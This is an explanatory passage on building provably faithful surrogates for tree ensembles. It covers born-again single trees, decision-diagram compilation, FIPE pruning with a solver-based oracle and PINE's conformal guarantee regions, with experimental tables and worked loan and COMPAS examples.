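Checking a proposed tree is no easier. Suppose the proposed surrogate for this forest is a single FALSE leaf. The two differ on an input exactly when that input solves the formula, so proving that they agree everywhere means proving that the formula has no solution. This is hard even for a one-leaf surrogate because the difficulty lies in the forest. Even proving that the forest makes the same decision throughout one box of cells is hard for the same reason.

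NP-hardness doesn't imply that a problem needs exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that is also sub-exponential, meaning that its exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question, remains open.

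None of this speeds up the construction of exact trees today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The reduction also turns formulas into forests, not forests into formulas, so a fast 3-SAT solver wouldn't by itself build trees.

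The size of the answer is a separate obstacle, and it has nothing to do with how fast anyone can solve 3-SAT. Consider 21 trees of equal weight, each of which tests one feature of its own and votes yes or no. A single exact tree has to go on testing features until one side has 11 votes. Let $L(a,b)$ be the fewest leaves it needs when "yes" is $a$ votes short of winning and "no" is $b$ votes short. The next test moves one side a vote closer, so

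$$L(a,b)=L(a-1,b)+L(a,b-1),\qquad L(a,0)=L(0,b)=1,$$

which gives $L(11,11)=\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432$. The forest itself has 42 leaves.

### How large the exact trees were

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer tested the method on six data sets where a forest of ten trees clearly outperformed a single tree trained in the usual way. They replaced each continuous feature with ten ordered levels, which leaves at most nine thresholds per feature and makes the search much easier. In ten-fold cross-validation they trained a forest of ten trees, each at most three comparisons deep, on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times over. The averages over the ten runs were:

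| Data set | Features | Leaves in forest | Depth of shallowest exact tree | Leaves in that tree | Fewest leaves in any exact tree | Leaves in shallowest tree after post-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61.1 | 12.5 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 46.7 | 8.9 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO | 17 | 47.3 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 8 | 42.6 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
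| Pima diabetes | 8 | 53.7 | 9.6 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 7 | 55.7 | 10.2 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | | 51.2 | 9.3 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

On average, the shallowest exact tree has eleven times as many leaves as the forest it replaces, though the breast cancer data set accounts for much of that. On half of the data sets (COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2), the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest. Leaf counts also understate how much easier a single tree is to follow. Tracing one prediction through the forest takes up to 30 comparisons and a count of ten votes, while the exact tree needs about nine comparisons and no counting.

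The size of a forest does not reliably predict the size of its exact tree. The ten FICO forests had from 40 to 52 leaves, but their shallowest exact trees had from 5 to 269 leaves. Each forest was trained on the same data with a different tenth set aside, so whether an auditor gets a one-page explanation or an unreadable one could depend on which tenth the developer set aside.

Running time grew exponentially with the number of features in tests on samples of the FICO data with 2 to 17 features, 2,500 examples and ten trees. Changing the number of trees from 3 to 20 mattered much less. More training examples made the search faster, because the trees were more alike and used fewer distinct thresholds. This may be why minimising depth took only 0.05 seconds on the full FICO data, with 17 features and over 10,000 examples, but 39 seconds on the breast cancer data, with 9 features and 683 examples.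 Minimising the number of leaves on the breast cancer data took 23 minutes.

For larger problems, a heuristic version still reproduces the forest exactly but may not find the smallest tree. For each box, it draws 1,000 random cells and splits at the threshold that best separates their decisions. If all 1,000 have the same decision, an integer-programming solver searches the box for a cell with a different one. If the solver finds one, the algorithm keeps splitting, and if it proves that none exists, the box becomes a leaf. A solver step that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists is called an oracle. The random cells only guide the choice of splits, so a poor sample can make the tree larger but cannot make it disagree with the forest.

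The heuristic took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 6.74 seconds for exact depth minimisation and 234 seconds for exact leaf minimisation. Its trees were on average 23% deeper than the optimum and had 20% more leaves. On breast cancer, both figures were between 44% and 49%, while on FICO the depth was optimal. The heuristic finished in under a minute on Miniboone, a data set with 50 features and more than 130,000 examples.

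### Pruning away the empty branches

Most of the leaves in these trees cover inputs that never appear in the training data, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer therefore added a post-pruning step. It checks each split, from the bottom of the tree up, to see whether both sides contain at least one training example. If one side is empty, it replaces the split with the other side.

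The average number of leaves falls from 567.0 to 32.8, fewer than in the original forest. On breast cancer, about 36 of 2,279 leaves remain, so more than 98% of the exact tree's leaves covered combinations of features that no training patient had.

Average accuracy is 0.804 for both the forest and the exact tree, which must match because they make the same predictions, and 0.803 for the pruned tree. Although the average barely changes, the detailed results show that post-pruning changed some predictions. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the pruned trees must have disagreed with the forests on at least 0.7% of the test patients. On Seeds, accuracy stayed at 0.790, but some predictions must have changed because the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.479 to 0.481.

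After post-pruning, the tree is no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest over the whole input space, or over any smaller region. It still agrees on every training example, because each one reaches the same leaf as before. But an input that would have followed a deleted branch now goes to the other side of the split, where the decision may be different.

The test for deletion also can't distinguish impossible inputs from rare ones. In each run on Seeds, 189 of the 210 examples are available for training. A box that holds 1% of all future inputs has about a 15% chance of containing none of those 189, since $0.99^{189}\approx0.15$. If it contained none, the pruning step would treat it the same way as a box of impossible inputs, such as pregnant men.

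A developer could use this procedure to identify a region where the pruned tree is guaranteed to agree with the forest. That region consists of the boxes that the surviving leaves covered before pruning. But pruning extends those leaves over the deleted branches and erases the old boundaries, so someone who has only the pruned tree cannot tell whether a new applicant falls inside an original box or in the space added later.

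### Compiling a forest into a diagram

The single tree is large partly because it must repeat identical subtrees wherever they occur. A decision diagram stores each distinct subtree once and lets several branches lead to it. For the 21 one-feature trees, only the vote count matters after any number of tests. The vote is undecided while each class has between 0 and 10 votes, which gives $11\times11=121$ possible counts. A diagram with 121 tests and two leaves can therefore replace the tree with 705,432 leaves.

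*Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) develops this approach for random forests and boosted trees. An earlier method by Gossen and Steffen turns each tree into a diagram whose leaves hold vote counts, adds the diagrams one by one, and then replaces each set of counts with the winning class. The diagram of vote counts can be far larger than the final diagram, in one case by a factor of 141.

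Murtovi's faster algorithm returns to the stacked tree but avoids building most of it. It follows the first tree down to a leaf, records the vote and continues into the second tree. It skips any branch that contradicts an earlier comparison, such as "income below 30,000" after "income above 40,000". It also stops as soon as one class is certain to win. This sometimes happens before half of the trees have voted, because the comparisons made so far already fix the votes of trees it has yet to visit. Before entering a tree, the algorithm removes comparisons that no longer affect that tree's vote.

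Murtovi tested the algorithm on 19 forests of 15 to 100 trees, each up to four comparisons deep. It was 20 times faster on average than an improved version of the earlier method, and the diagrams were about the same size. Five of the results show how widely that size varies:

| Data set | Features | Trees | Nodes in forest | Nodes in exact diagram | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,904 | 65 | 0.015 |
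| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,734 | 0.054 |
| Banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,998 | 46,417 | 0.58 |
| Segmentation | 19 | 15 | 329 | 8,341,151 | 91 |
| Twonorm | 29 | 15 | 465 | 11,170,913 | 170 |

The xd6 forest uses only nine distinct comparisons, so its 100 trees are highly redundant and the diagram is a fraction of their size. The Twonorm forest has few trees but many features, and its diagram has 24,000 times as many nodes as the forest. As in the born-again experiments, the number of features seems to matter more than the number of trees.

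On a machine with 502 gigabytes of memory, the born-again algorithm finished on only 6 of the 19 forests before running out. On those six, Murtovi's algorithm was between 30 and 832 times faster, and its diagrams were smaller than the trees. The comparison isn't quite even, because the born-again algorithm guarantees the smallest possible tree and Murtovi's has no such guarantee for its diagrams. But the results show that the born-again algorithm depends on small forests with few levels per feature. The Banknote forest has 614 distinct comparisons on four features, far more than ten levels per feature would allow.

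Nobody can read a diagram with eleven million nodes, but a program can still use it. One common use is to find a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Once it had compiled a random forest, Murtovi's software found such sets about 7,300 times faster than a leading method that calls a logic solver for each one.

Even a small diagram can be hard for people to read. Murtovi compiled 20 trees trained on the Iris flower data into a diagram of 310 nodes and concedes that it may look overwhelming. One flower's route through it took nine comparisons, although knowing that the petal was at least 0.75 wide and less than 2.45 long was enough to determine its class. An exact diagram's route to a decision is correct but may be much longer than necessary.

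As with post-pruning, a developer can give up exact agreement with the forest to reduce computation. One variant of the earlier diagram method stops once a class is likely, but not certain, to win, based on how similar vote counts turned out in the past. It ran 52 times faster than the unmodified method and lost 0.8% in test accuracy on average, but it doesn't identify any region where the finished diagram is guaranteed to match the forest.

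*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi, 2024) limits the surrogate to a single tree no deeper than the trees in the forest, however complicated the forest is. To make up for the lost depth, each split may compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. A mixed-integer program chooses the splits that best reproduce the forest's decisions on the available examples. The tree's agreement with the forest extends only to those examples, and a reader has to interpret a weighted sum at every step.

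## How many trees can be removed without changing any decision?

Replacing a forest with one exact tree often makes the model larger. Pruning can't do that, because it only deletes and reweights the original trees. Emine, Forel, Malek and Vidal present an algorithm for this in *Free Lunch in the Forest*. They call it FIPE, for Functionally Identical Pruning of Ensembles, and it solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(x;w)=H(x;\alpha)\ \text{ for every } x\in\mathcal X,$$

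where $\alpha$ holds the original weights, $w$ the new ones, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. A tree with weight zero has no say in the vote, so the developer can delete it. The solution is the smallest faithful surrogate that anyone can make by reweighting the original trees.

The problem is NP-hard, by the same 3-SAT argument used for single exact trees. It also has at least one constraint per cell, usually far too many to write down.

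### The loop

FIPE gets around the number of constraints by starting with a few and adding others only when they turn out to matter:

1. Take a finite list of inputs, such as the training data. Find the smallest set of weights that reproduces the original decisions on that list. This step is the pruner.
2. Search the whole input space for a counterexample, an input on which the pruned and original ensembles decide differently. This step is the oracle.
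3. If the oracle finds counterexamples, add them to the list and return to step 1. If it proves that there are none, stop.

The three-tree loan example takes three rounds. The pruner starts with two incomes, 20,000 and 60,000. Every tree gives the same decision as the full vote on both, so the pruner can keep any one tree. If it keeps the one that approves above 30,000, the oracle returns 35,000, which the full vote refuses and this tree approves. The pruner might then switch to the tree that approves above 50,000, and the oracle returns 45,000, which the full vote approves and this tree refuses. Only the middle tree matches the full vote on all four incomes. The pruner keeps it, the oracle finds no counterexample, and the loop ends.

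The final answer is a true minimum, even though the pruner never uses most of the constraints. With fewer constraints, it can't return more trees than the full problem requires. Once the oracle confirms that those trees are faithful everywhere, they also solve the full problem, so the full problem can't require more. A developer who stops the loop early doesn't have a faithful surrogate yet, but does have a lower bound on its size. Vidal and Ferry class FIPE as a cutting-plane algorithm, a standard type in optimisation, because each new constraint cuts away weights the pruner could otherwise have chosen.

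### Counting trees or adding up weights

For each listed input $x_i$, which the original ensemble assigns to class $c_i$, and for every other class $c$, the pruner requires

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\big(h_m^{(c_i)}(x_i)-h_m^{(c)}(x_i)\big)\ \ge\ 1.$$

Faithfulness only requires this lead to be above zero, but solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so the constraint requires a lead of at least 1. This doesn't rule out any faithful choice of trees, because if every lead on the list is positive, scaling up the weights makes every lead at least 1.

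To count trees, the pruner needs a binary variable $u_m$ for each one. It minimises $\sum_m u_m$ subject to $w_m\le W u_m$, where $W$ is a ceiling on the weights, so a tree with $u_m=0$ must have weight zero. This mixed-integer program can be slow to solve.

The substitute problem minimises the sum of the weights, $\sum_m w_m$, under the same lead constraints. This is a linear program, which solvers handle much faster. The finished surrogate is just as faithful, since the oracle tests it in the same way, but it may have more trees than necessary.

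Suppose five trees of equal weight vote between two classes. Each tree is outvoted by the other four in some cell, and no two trees are ever outvoted together. Any three trees reproduce every decision, because at most one of them is ever outvoted. With a weight of 1 each, their smallest lead is $2-1=1$ and their total weight is 3. Keeping all five trees with a weight of $\tfrac13$ each gives the same smallest lead, $\tfrac43-\tfrac13=1$, with a total weight of only $\tfrac53$. Minimizing the number of trees therefore keeps three, while minimizing the total weight for this lead keeps all five.

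The substitute favours the five trees because minimising total weight while keeping every lead at 1 or more is equivalent to maximising the smallest lead relative to the total weight. For two classes, Vidal and Ferry give the same program for LPBoost, a method for training ensembles, except that LPBoost uses the true labels where FIPE uses the ensemble's decisions. They report as an empirical observation that minimising total weight tends to leave many weights at zero.

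### How the oracle searches every input

Take two classes, $y$ and $c$. The oracle looks for an input that the original ensemble assigns to $y$, but to which the pruned ensemble gives a higher score for $c$:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\big(h_m^{(c)}(x)-h_m^{(y)}(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\big(h_m^{(y)}(x)-h_m^{(y')}(x)\big)\ge\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } y'\ne y.$$

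Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that again stands in for a strict inequality. If the maximum is above zero, the input is a counterexample. The oracle solves one such program for each ordered pair of classes, or two programs for two classes and six for three. If the solver finds several counterexamples along the way, FIPE adds them all.

The oracle can search over combinations of leaves instead of feature values, because the leaves an input reaches determine all its scores. For every node $v$ of every tree $m$, a variable $f_{m,v}$ is 1 if the input passes through that node and 0 otherwise. It is 1 at the root, and at each split the values for the two children add up to the value for the parent, so exactly one leaf in each tree has the value 1. The only binary variables this requires indicate whether the input goes left at each level of each tree, so fifty trees of depth three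 need 150 of them. Every $f_{m,v}$ is then forced to be 0 or 1 without being declared binary.

These constraints alone would allow nonsense. The solver could send a loan applicant down the "above 50,000" branch of one tree and the "30,000 or less" branch of another. To prevent this, the oracle sorts all the thresholds $t_{j,1}<t_{j,2}<\dots$ that the ensemble uses for feature $j$ and adds a variable $\mu_{j,r}$ for each, which is 0 when $x_j\le t_{j,r}$ and 1 when $x_j$ is higher. Then

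$$\mu_{j,r}\ge\mu_{j,r+1},\qquad f_{m,\text{left}(v)}\le 1-\mu_{j,r},\qquad f_{m,\text{right}(v)}\le \mu_{j,r}$$

for every node $v$ that splits feature $j$ at $t_{j,r}$. An applicant who earns more than 50,000 also earns more than 30,000, and every tree has to respect that. When the solver has found a consistent set of leaves, FIPE takes the centre of the matching cell as the counterexample, which is why the loan example produced 35,000 and 45,000.

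A categorical feature has one variable per category, and exactly one of them must equal 1. If COMPAS recorded prior offences as a single categorical feature, this rule would exclude the impossible case of a defendant with both no prior offences and more than three. In these experiments, COMPAS consists of twelve separate yes/no features, so the oracle treats every combination of answers as a possible input. The meaning of "every input" therefore depends partly on how the data is coded.

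### Why the loop ends, and what the certificate depends on

Once an input is on the list, the pruner's weights give the original decision throughout that input's cell, so the oracle never returns the same cell twice. The loop must stop because there are finitely many cells. *Free Lunch in the Forest* bounds the number of oracle calls by the product of the trees' leaf counts. For 1,000 trees with two leaves each, that bound is $2^{1000}$, which is too large to help predict the actual number. The actual runs needed a few hundred calls at most, presumably because weights that preserve the decision in the most restrictive cells usually preserve it in the others.

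Anyone can check a counterexample by running both ensembles on it, but the claim that none exists depends on the solver finishing its search. Yajima and Matsui, whose method builds on FIPE, warn that a search that reaches its time limit without finding a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Stopping the pruner early is less serious because the oracle still tests the surrogate on every input, although the surrogate may be larger than necessary.

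Numerical error is a subtler problem. Both FIPE and Yajima and Matsui's method use Gurobi, a commercial solver that works with rounded numbers. By default, it allows an error of $10^{-6}$ in a constraint and $10^{-5}$ in a variable that should be a whole number, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. The example code on PyPI's *FIPE* page rescales the original weights so that the largest is 100,000. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero, a tree with a weight of 100,000 can add 1 to a class total that should not include it. That error is far larger than the code's $\varepsilon$, which is $10^{-6}$.

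An error like this will often produce a false counterexample, which can be caught by running both ensembles on it. The error could also cause the solver to miss a real counterexample, and that would go unnoticed. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says the company can't provide a mathematical proof that the solution to a mixed-integer program is optimal. A FIPE certificate is therefore strong evidence from a mature solver, but not a proof that a proof checker has verified line by line. All the pruned ensembles in the experiments matched their originals on every test input, which is reassuring, though an unfaithful surrogate can pass the same test.

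A third weakness is that the certificate doesn't cover inputs on which the original ensemble ties, because the oracle only considers inputs on which that ensemble's chosen class leads by at least $\varepsilon$. AdaBoost's unequal weights make exact ties unlikely, but 50 trees with equal votes can easily split 25 to 25.

The pruned ensemble can tie as well. The paper defines the oracle to report an input only if another class is strictly ahead. In the example of the impossible defendant, $h_1$ and $h_2$ with equal weights would therefore pass the oracle, although they tie in two of the four cells. The pruner would reject the pair only if one of the tied cells was already on its list. The oracle would report these ties if it treated a maximum of exactly zero as a counterexample.

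### Results for AdaBoost

Emine and colleagues tested FIPE on 11 data sets with between 210 and 38,474 rows. They trained AdaBoost ensembles of single-comparison trees on 80% of each data set and repeated this for five random splits. Each run had one processor core and 4 gigabytes of memory.

The two objectives, minimizing the number of trees kept and minimizing the sum of their weights, could be compared on ensembles of 50 trees. They kept the same number of trees on average on ten of the 11 data sets. On Seeds, minimizing the number kept 8.8 trees and minimizing the weights kept 9.8. Across all the data sets, about 19 of the 50 trees remained on average. Minimizing the number took 10 minutes on average and minimizing the weights took less than one, but most of that difference comes from Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, where they took 75 minutes and two minutes. Minimizing the number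 was slightly faster on ELEC2, HTRU2 and PoL.

For larger ensembles they used only the substitute:

| Data set | Features | Kept of 50 (by count) | Kept of 100 | Kept of 1,000 | Oracle calls for 1,000 | Minutes for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 numeric | 20.2 | 26.4 | 45.4 | 62 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 12 yes/no | 12.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16 | 10 |
| ELEC2 | 7 numeric | 12.4 | 20.2 | 104.4 | 97 | 442 |
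| FICO | 17 yes/no | 16.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 25 | 24 |
| House-16H | 16 numeric | 34.8 | 55.4 | 150.6 | 172 | 452 |
| HTRU2 | 8 numeric | 9.4 | 29.0 | 99.0 | 128 | 311 |
| Ionosphere | 32 numeric, 1 yes/no | 26.6 | 41.6 | 113.8 | 156 | 117 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 numeric | 25.0 | 35.8 | 96.0 | 126 | 69 |
| PoL | 26 numeric | 15.6 | 18.2 | 74.8 | 88 | 134 |
| Seeds | 7 numeric | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.7 |
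| Spambase | 57 numeric | 26.4 | 42.2 | 147.8 | 204 | 317 |
| Average | | 18.9 | 28.1 | 79.3 | 98 | 172 |

On average, pruning left 28.13 of 100 trees and 79.33 of 1,000, so an ensemble ten times as large kept less than three times as many trees. According to the paper's text, fewer than 200 oracle calls were enough, which is true for every data set except Spambase. The longest of these runs, on House-16H, took about seven and a half hours.

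The extra trees did little for accuracy, which averaged 85.55% with 100 trees and 85.66% with 1,000. On Pima, accuracy fell from 77.92% with 50 trees to 74.68% with 1,000. A developer who hasn't yet settled on a model could therefore train 100 trees, keep 28 and lose almost no accuracy. An auditor doesn't have this option, because the model to be explained is already in use.

### Why 18 trees are enough for FICO

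On FICO, FIPE kept 18 trees whether the original ensemble had 100, 200, 500 or 1,000. The data explain much of this. They consist of 17 yes/no features, and every tree asks about just one of them. However many trees vote, the gap between the two classes' totals is a simple points system,

$$b+a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_{17}x_{17},$$

with one number for each feature and a constant. Each tree contributes its own small set of these 18 numbers, and the ensemble adds the sets together with non-negative weights. By a standard result in geometry, Carathéodory's theorem, at most 18 of the trees are enough to reproduce any such sum exactly. COMPAS has 12 yes/no features, so 13 trees are always enough there, and FIPE kept 13.0 of 1,000.

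Numeric features behave differently because every distinct threshold adds another number to the points system. A larger ensemble uses more thresholds, so more trees must be kept. On HTRU2, which has eight numeric features, the number of trees kept rose from 9.4 of 50 to 99.0 of 1,000. For single-comparison trees and two classes, the limit depends on the number of distinct comparisons and hardly at all on the number of trees. The "18 of 1,000" result is correct, but it may not carry over to data with many numeric features.

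The same reasoning explains why a late tree can become important after pruning, even though AdaBoost tends to give early trees larger weights than later ones. In a FICO ensemble of 200 trees, tree 180 had a weight of about 30 before pruning and about 1,300 after, while many early trees were removed. The two weights are on different scales, but the tree clearly went from a minor role to a major one.

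Emine and colleagues take this to mean that some late trees have more predictive power than their original weights suggest. A simpler explanation for FICO is that many trees must use the same question, since there are 200 trees and only 17 questions. If tree 5 has a weight of 500, tree 180 has a weight of 30 and they always vote alike, deleting tree 5 and raising tree 180's weight to 530 changes nothing. Deleting tree 180 and raising tree 5's weight to 530 works just as well. The large weight then reflects how much the question matters to the ensemble, not how important tree 180 is.

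### Ordinary pruning at the same size

Most pruning methods start from a target size and look for the best trees to fill it. Emine and colleagues compared FIPE with three of them, giving each the number of trees that FIPE had kept. Individual contribution (IC) ranks trees by what each adds to the ensemble, while DREP and individual margin diversity (IMD) also favour trees that differ from one another. The averages over all data sets were:

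| Method | Fidelity, 100 trees | Accuracy, 100 trees | Fidelity, 1,000 trees | Accuracy, 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | 100.00% | 85.55% | 100.00% | 85.66% |
| DREP | 87.56% | 81.68% | 85.72% | 80.70% |
| IC | 87.50% | 80.56% | 82.85% | 79.04% |
| IMD | 37.08% | 41.08% | 34.95% | 38.30% |

At 100 trees, the two better methods changed about one decision in eight, although accuracy fell by only four or five percentage points.

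IMD's poor result is hard to trust, because ten of the 11 data sets have two classes, where coin flips would agree with the original half the time. In Yajima and Matsui's later tests on XGBoost, a widely used boosting package, the same method reached an average fidelity of 88.5%, so its failure here probably has to do with the AdaBoost setup. FIPE also both chooses trees and reweights them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Part of FIPE's lead over methods that mainly choose a subset may come from the new weights.

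### Deeper trees are much harder to remove

Single-comparison trees are the easiest case. The appendix to *Free Lunch in the Forest* repeats the experiment with random forests and three kinds of gradient boosting, including XGBoost, at depths of one and three. With the cheaper objective, the average share of trees that remained was:

| Ensemble | Depth | 50 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
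| Random forest | 1 | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| Random forest | 3 | 77% | 68% | 59% |
| XGBoost | 1 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 77% | 72% | 64% |

Tree depth affects how many trees can be removed far more than the training method does. At depth three, a tree can combine several features and has up to eight leaves, so two trees are much less likely to duplicate each other. Yajima and Matsui suggest that deeper trees create more localised decision regions, so more trees are partly useful and therefore hard to remove.

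On some data sets, pruning removed almost no trees, which the averages don't show. For XGBoost ensembles of 100 trees of depth three, FIPE kept 97 trees on ELEC2 and all 100 on House-16H, compared with 40 on COMPAS. The House-16H runs took an average of 12.6 hours. With 200 trees, FIPE removed about ten on House-16H and twelve on ELEC2. Random forests were somewhat easier to prune, with 127 of 200 trees left on ELEC2 and 173 on House-16H, but the ELEC2 runs took 15.6 hours.

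At depth three, the two objectives also no longer give the same results. The appendix compares them on ensembles of 50 trees for four training methods and 11 data sets, and the objective that takes less computation kept more trees in all 44 comparisons. For XGBoost, it kept 38.5 trees on average, compared with 31.5 for the exact count. On COMPAS, the figures were 25 and 14. The shares in the table therefore overstate how many deeper trees are necessary. The size of the overstatement is unknown for 100 or 200 trees, because the appendix does not report the exact count at those sizes.

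Finding the true minimum can be very slow. For XGBoost on Spambase, it took 15 hours with only 50 trees of depth three, while the substitute took a little over two hours. In their own tests on random forests and AdaBoost, with a 20-hour limit, Akkerman and colleagues could run the exact version only on ensembles of 50 single-comparison trees.

### What is free about the "free lunch"

The title *Free Lunch in the Forest* refers to getting the original model's performance from a fraction of its trees. The pruned ensemble makes the same decisions as the original whenever the certificate holds. The abstract also calls the pruning "lossless for any aggregated metric", which is true of metrics computed from decisions, such as accuracy or the shares of women and men a bank refuses, but not of metrics computed from scores. Pruning can change how well the scores rank applicants by risk, or how closely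 predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, because FIPE only requires the class predicted by the original ensemble to keep the highest score. A bank that needs those metrics has to compute them on the original ensemble.

Pruning can also take many hours of computing time, may hardly shrink the ensemble, and requires a Gurobi licence, which is free only for academic use. If the goal is a model that needs fewer resources to run, a few hours of one-off computation may be well worth it. For explanation, the size of the pruned ensemble matters more. The 18 trees left on FICO amount to a scorecard that a person can read in a few minutes, whereas 97 trees of depth three are no easier to follow than 100.

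Emine and colleagues propose two extensions. The first is an approximate oracle, which would be faster but would lose the certificate. The second keeps the certificate but requires faithfulness only on part of the input space, such as the plausible observations. They expect that this restriction might allow stronger compression.

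## What is gained by guaranteeing agreement only on plausible inputs?

Yajima and Matsui tested that expectation with PINE, short for Pruning with In-distribution Equivalence. Their simplest demonstration uses synthetic data with two features and an ensemble of 30 trees. Pruning that preserved every decision in the input space kept 11 trees, partly to reproduce fine boundaries in a corner that held no data. PINE allowed decisions in that corner to change and kept only four trees.

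PINE uses the same loop of pruner and oracle as FIPE, but limits where the oracle searches. Each input $x$ gets a plausibility score $s(x)$, with lower scores for more typical inputs, and the oracle looks for counterexamples only in the guarantee region

$$R(\alpha)=\{x:\ s(x)\le\tau(\alpha)\}.$$

The developer chooses the miscoverage level $\alpha$, the largest allowed probability that a future input falls outside the region. The data then determine the threshold $\tau(\alpha)$. The main experiments used 64% of each data set (the fit set) to train the ensemble and the score, 16% to set the threshold and 20% to test the result.

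### Scoring how typical an input is

The score comes from a Chow-Liu tree, a way of approximating the joint distribution of many features that dates from 1968. It is a tree of features and has nothing to do with decision trees. The method first sorts the values of each numeric feature into bins. PINE uses four, with about a quarter of the fit set in each. For every pair of features, it then computes the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature's bin helps to predict the other's. Finally, it links the features into the tree with the largest total mutual information. One feature $r$ is the root, and every other feature $j$ has a parent, $\text{pa}(j)$. The probability of a combination of bins $\tilde x$ is then

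$$p(\tilde x)=p(\tilde x_r)\prod_{j\ne r}p\big(\tilde x_j\mid \tilde x_{\text{pa}(j)}\big),\qquad s(x)=-\ln p(\tilde x).$$

The two features from the example of the impossible defendant show how this works. Again $a=1$ means "no prior offences" and $b=1$ means "more than three". Suppose the fit set has 1,000 defendants, and take $a$ as the root. A combination that never occurs would have probability zero and an infinite score, so the method adds a small number to every count, here one. The impossible case $a=b=1$ then has probability

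$$p(a=1)\,p(b=1\mid a=1)=\frac{501}{1002}\times\frac{1}{502}\approx0.001.$$

| Prior offences | Defendants in fit set | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.499 | 0.70 |
| One to three | 300 | 0.300 | 1.20 |
| More than three | 200 | 0.200 | 1.61 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Any threshold between 1.61 and 6.91 keeps all the real defendants and excludes the impossible one. A simpler model that treated the features as independent would give the impossible case a probability of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, the same as for defendants with more than three prior offences, so no threshold could separate the two.

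But a Chow-Liu tree does not catch every impossible input. COMPAS has 12 features, so the tree links only 11 of the 66 pairs. If two values contradict each other and their features are not linked, the score may not reflect the contradiction. Even a linked contradiction adds only a limited amount to the score. The fit set for Adult, a data set of census records, has about 20,800 people, so with one added to each count, a pair of values that never occurs together adds about 10 at most. If the other features all have common values, the total may still be below the threshold.

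The bins must also fit the ensemble's cells. The oracle distinguishes inputs only by which side of each split threshold they lie on, so a bin boundary between two thresholds would cut through a cell, and the oracle could miss counterexamples there. PINE therefore moves each boundary to the nearest ensemble threshold. The outermost bins have no outer limit, so an income of ten billion gets the same score as any other income in the top quarter.

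Yajima and Matsui also tried a score based on how often the training data reach each leaf of the original trees, and another based on isolation forests, which Akkerman and colleagues use. They chose Chow-Liu trees as their main option because these capture pairwise dependence and add relatively few variables to the oracle's search.

### Setting the threshold by split conformal calibration

The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical technique that normally puts a margin of error around a model's predictions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the split version to a paper from 2002. PINE applies it to the inputs alone:

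1. Compute the scores of $n$ calibration inputs that played no part in fitting the ensemble or the score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set $\tau(\alpha)$ to the $k$-th lowest, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

If $k = n+1$, there is no such score, and the region becomes the whole input space. With $\alpha=0.05$, this happens when there are fewer than 19 calibration inputs.

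The justification is a short argument about ranks. Assume that the calibration inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If no scores tie, the new input's score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so it is at or below the $k$-th lowest calibration score with probability

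$$\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The region's coverage does not depend on how well the Chow-Liu tree describes the data. A score that assigned an arbitrary number to each combination of bins would produce a region with the same coverage, but that region would be no more typical of the data than the rest of the space. Good coverage is therefore not evidence that the region separates plausible inputs from implausible ones.

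A surrogate that is faithful on a region agrees with the opaque model at least as often as inputs fall inside that region. If the oracle proves that $R(\alpha)$ contains no counterexample, the two models therefore make the same decision on a future input with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee requires the solver to finish its search. It also assumes exchangeability, so it can fail if next year's applicants differ from this year's.

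In the example, suppose 250 calibration defendants divide in the same proportions as the fit set, so that 125 score 0.70, 75 score 1.20 and 50 score 1.61. For $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 239 and the threshold is 1.61, so the region contains every real defendant. For $\alpha=0.4$, $k$ is 151 and the threshold drops to 1.20. The region then excludes everyone with more than three prior offences, although they make up a fifth of all defendants and so are neither impossible nor unusual. For $\alpha=0.8$, the region contains only defendants with no prior offences.

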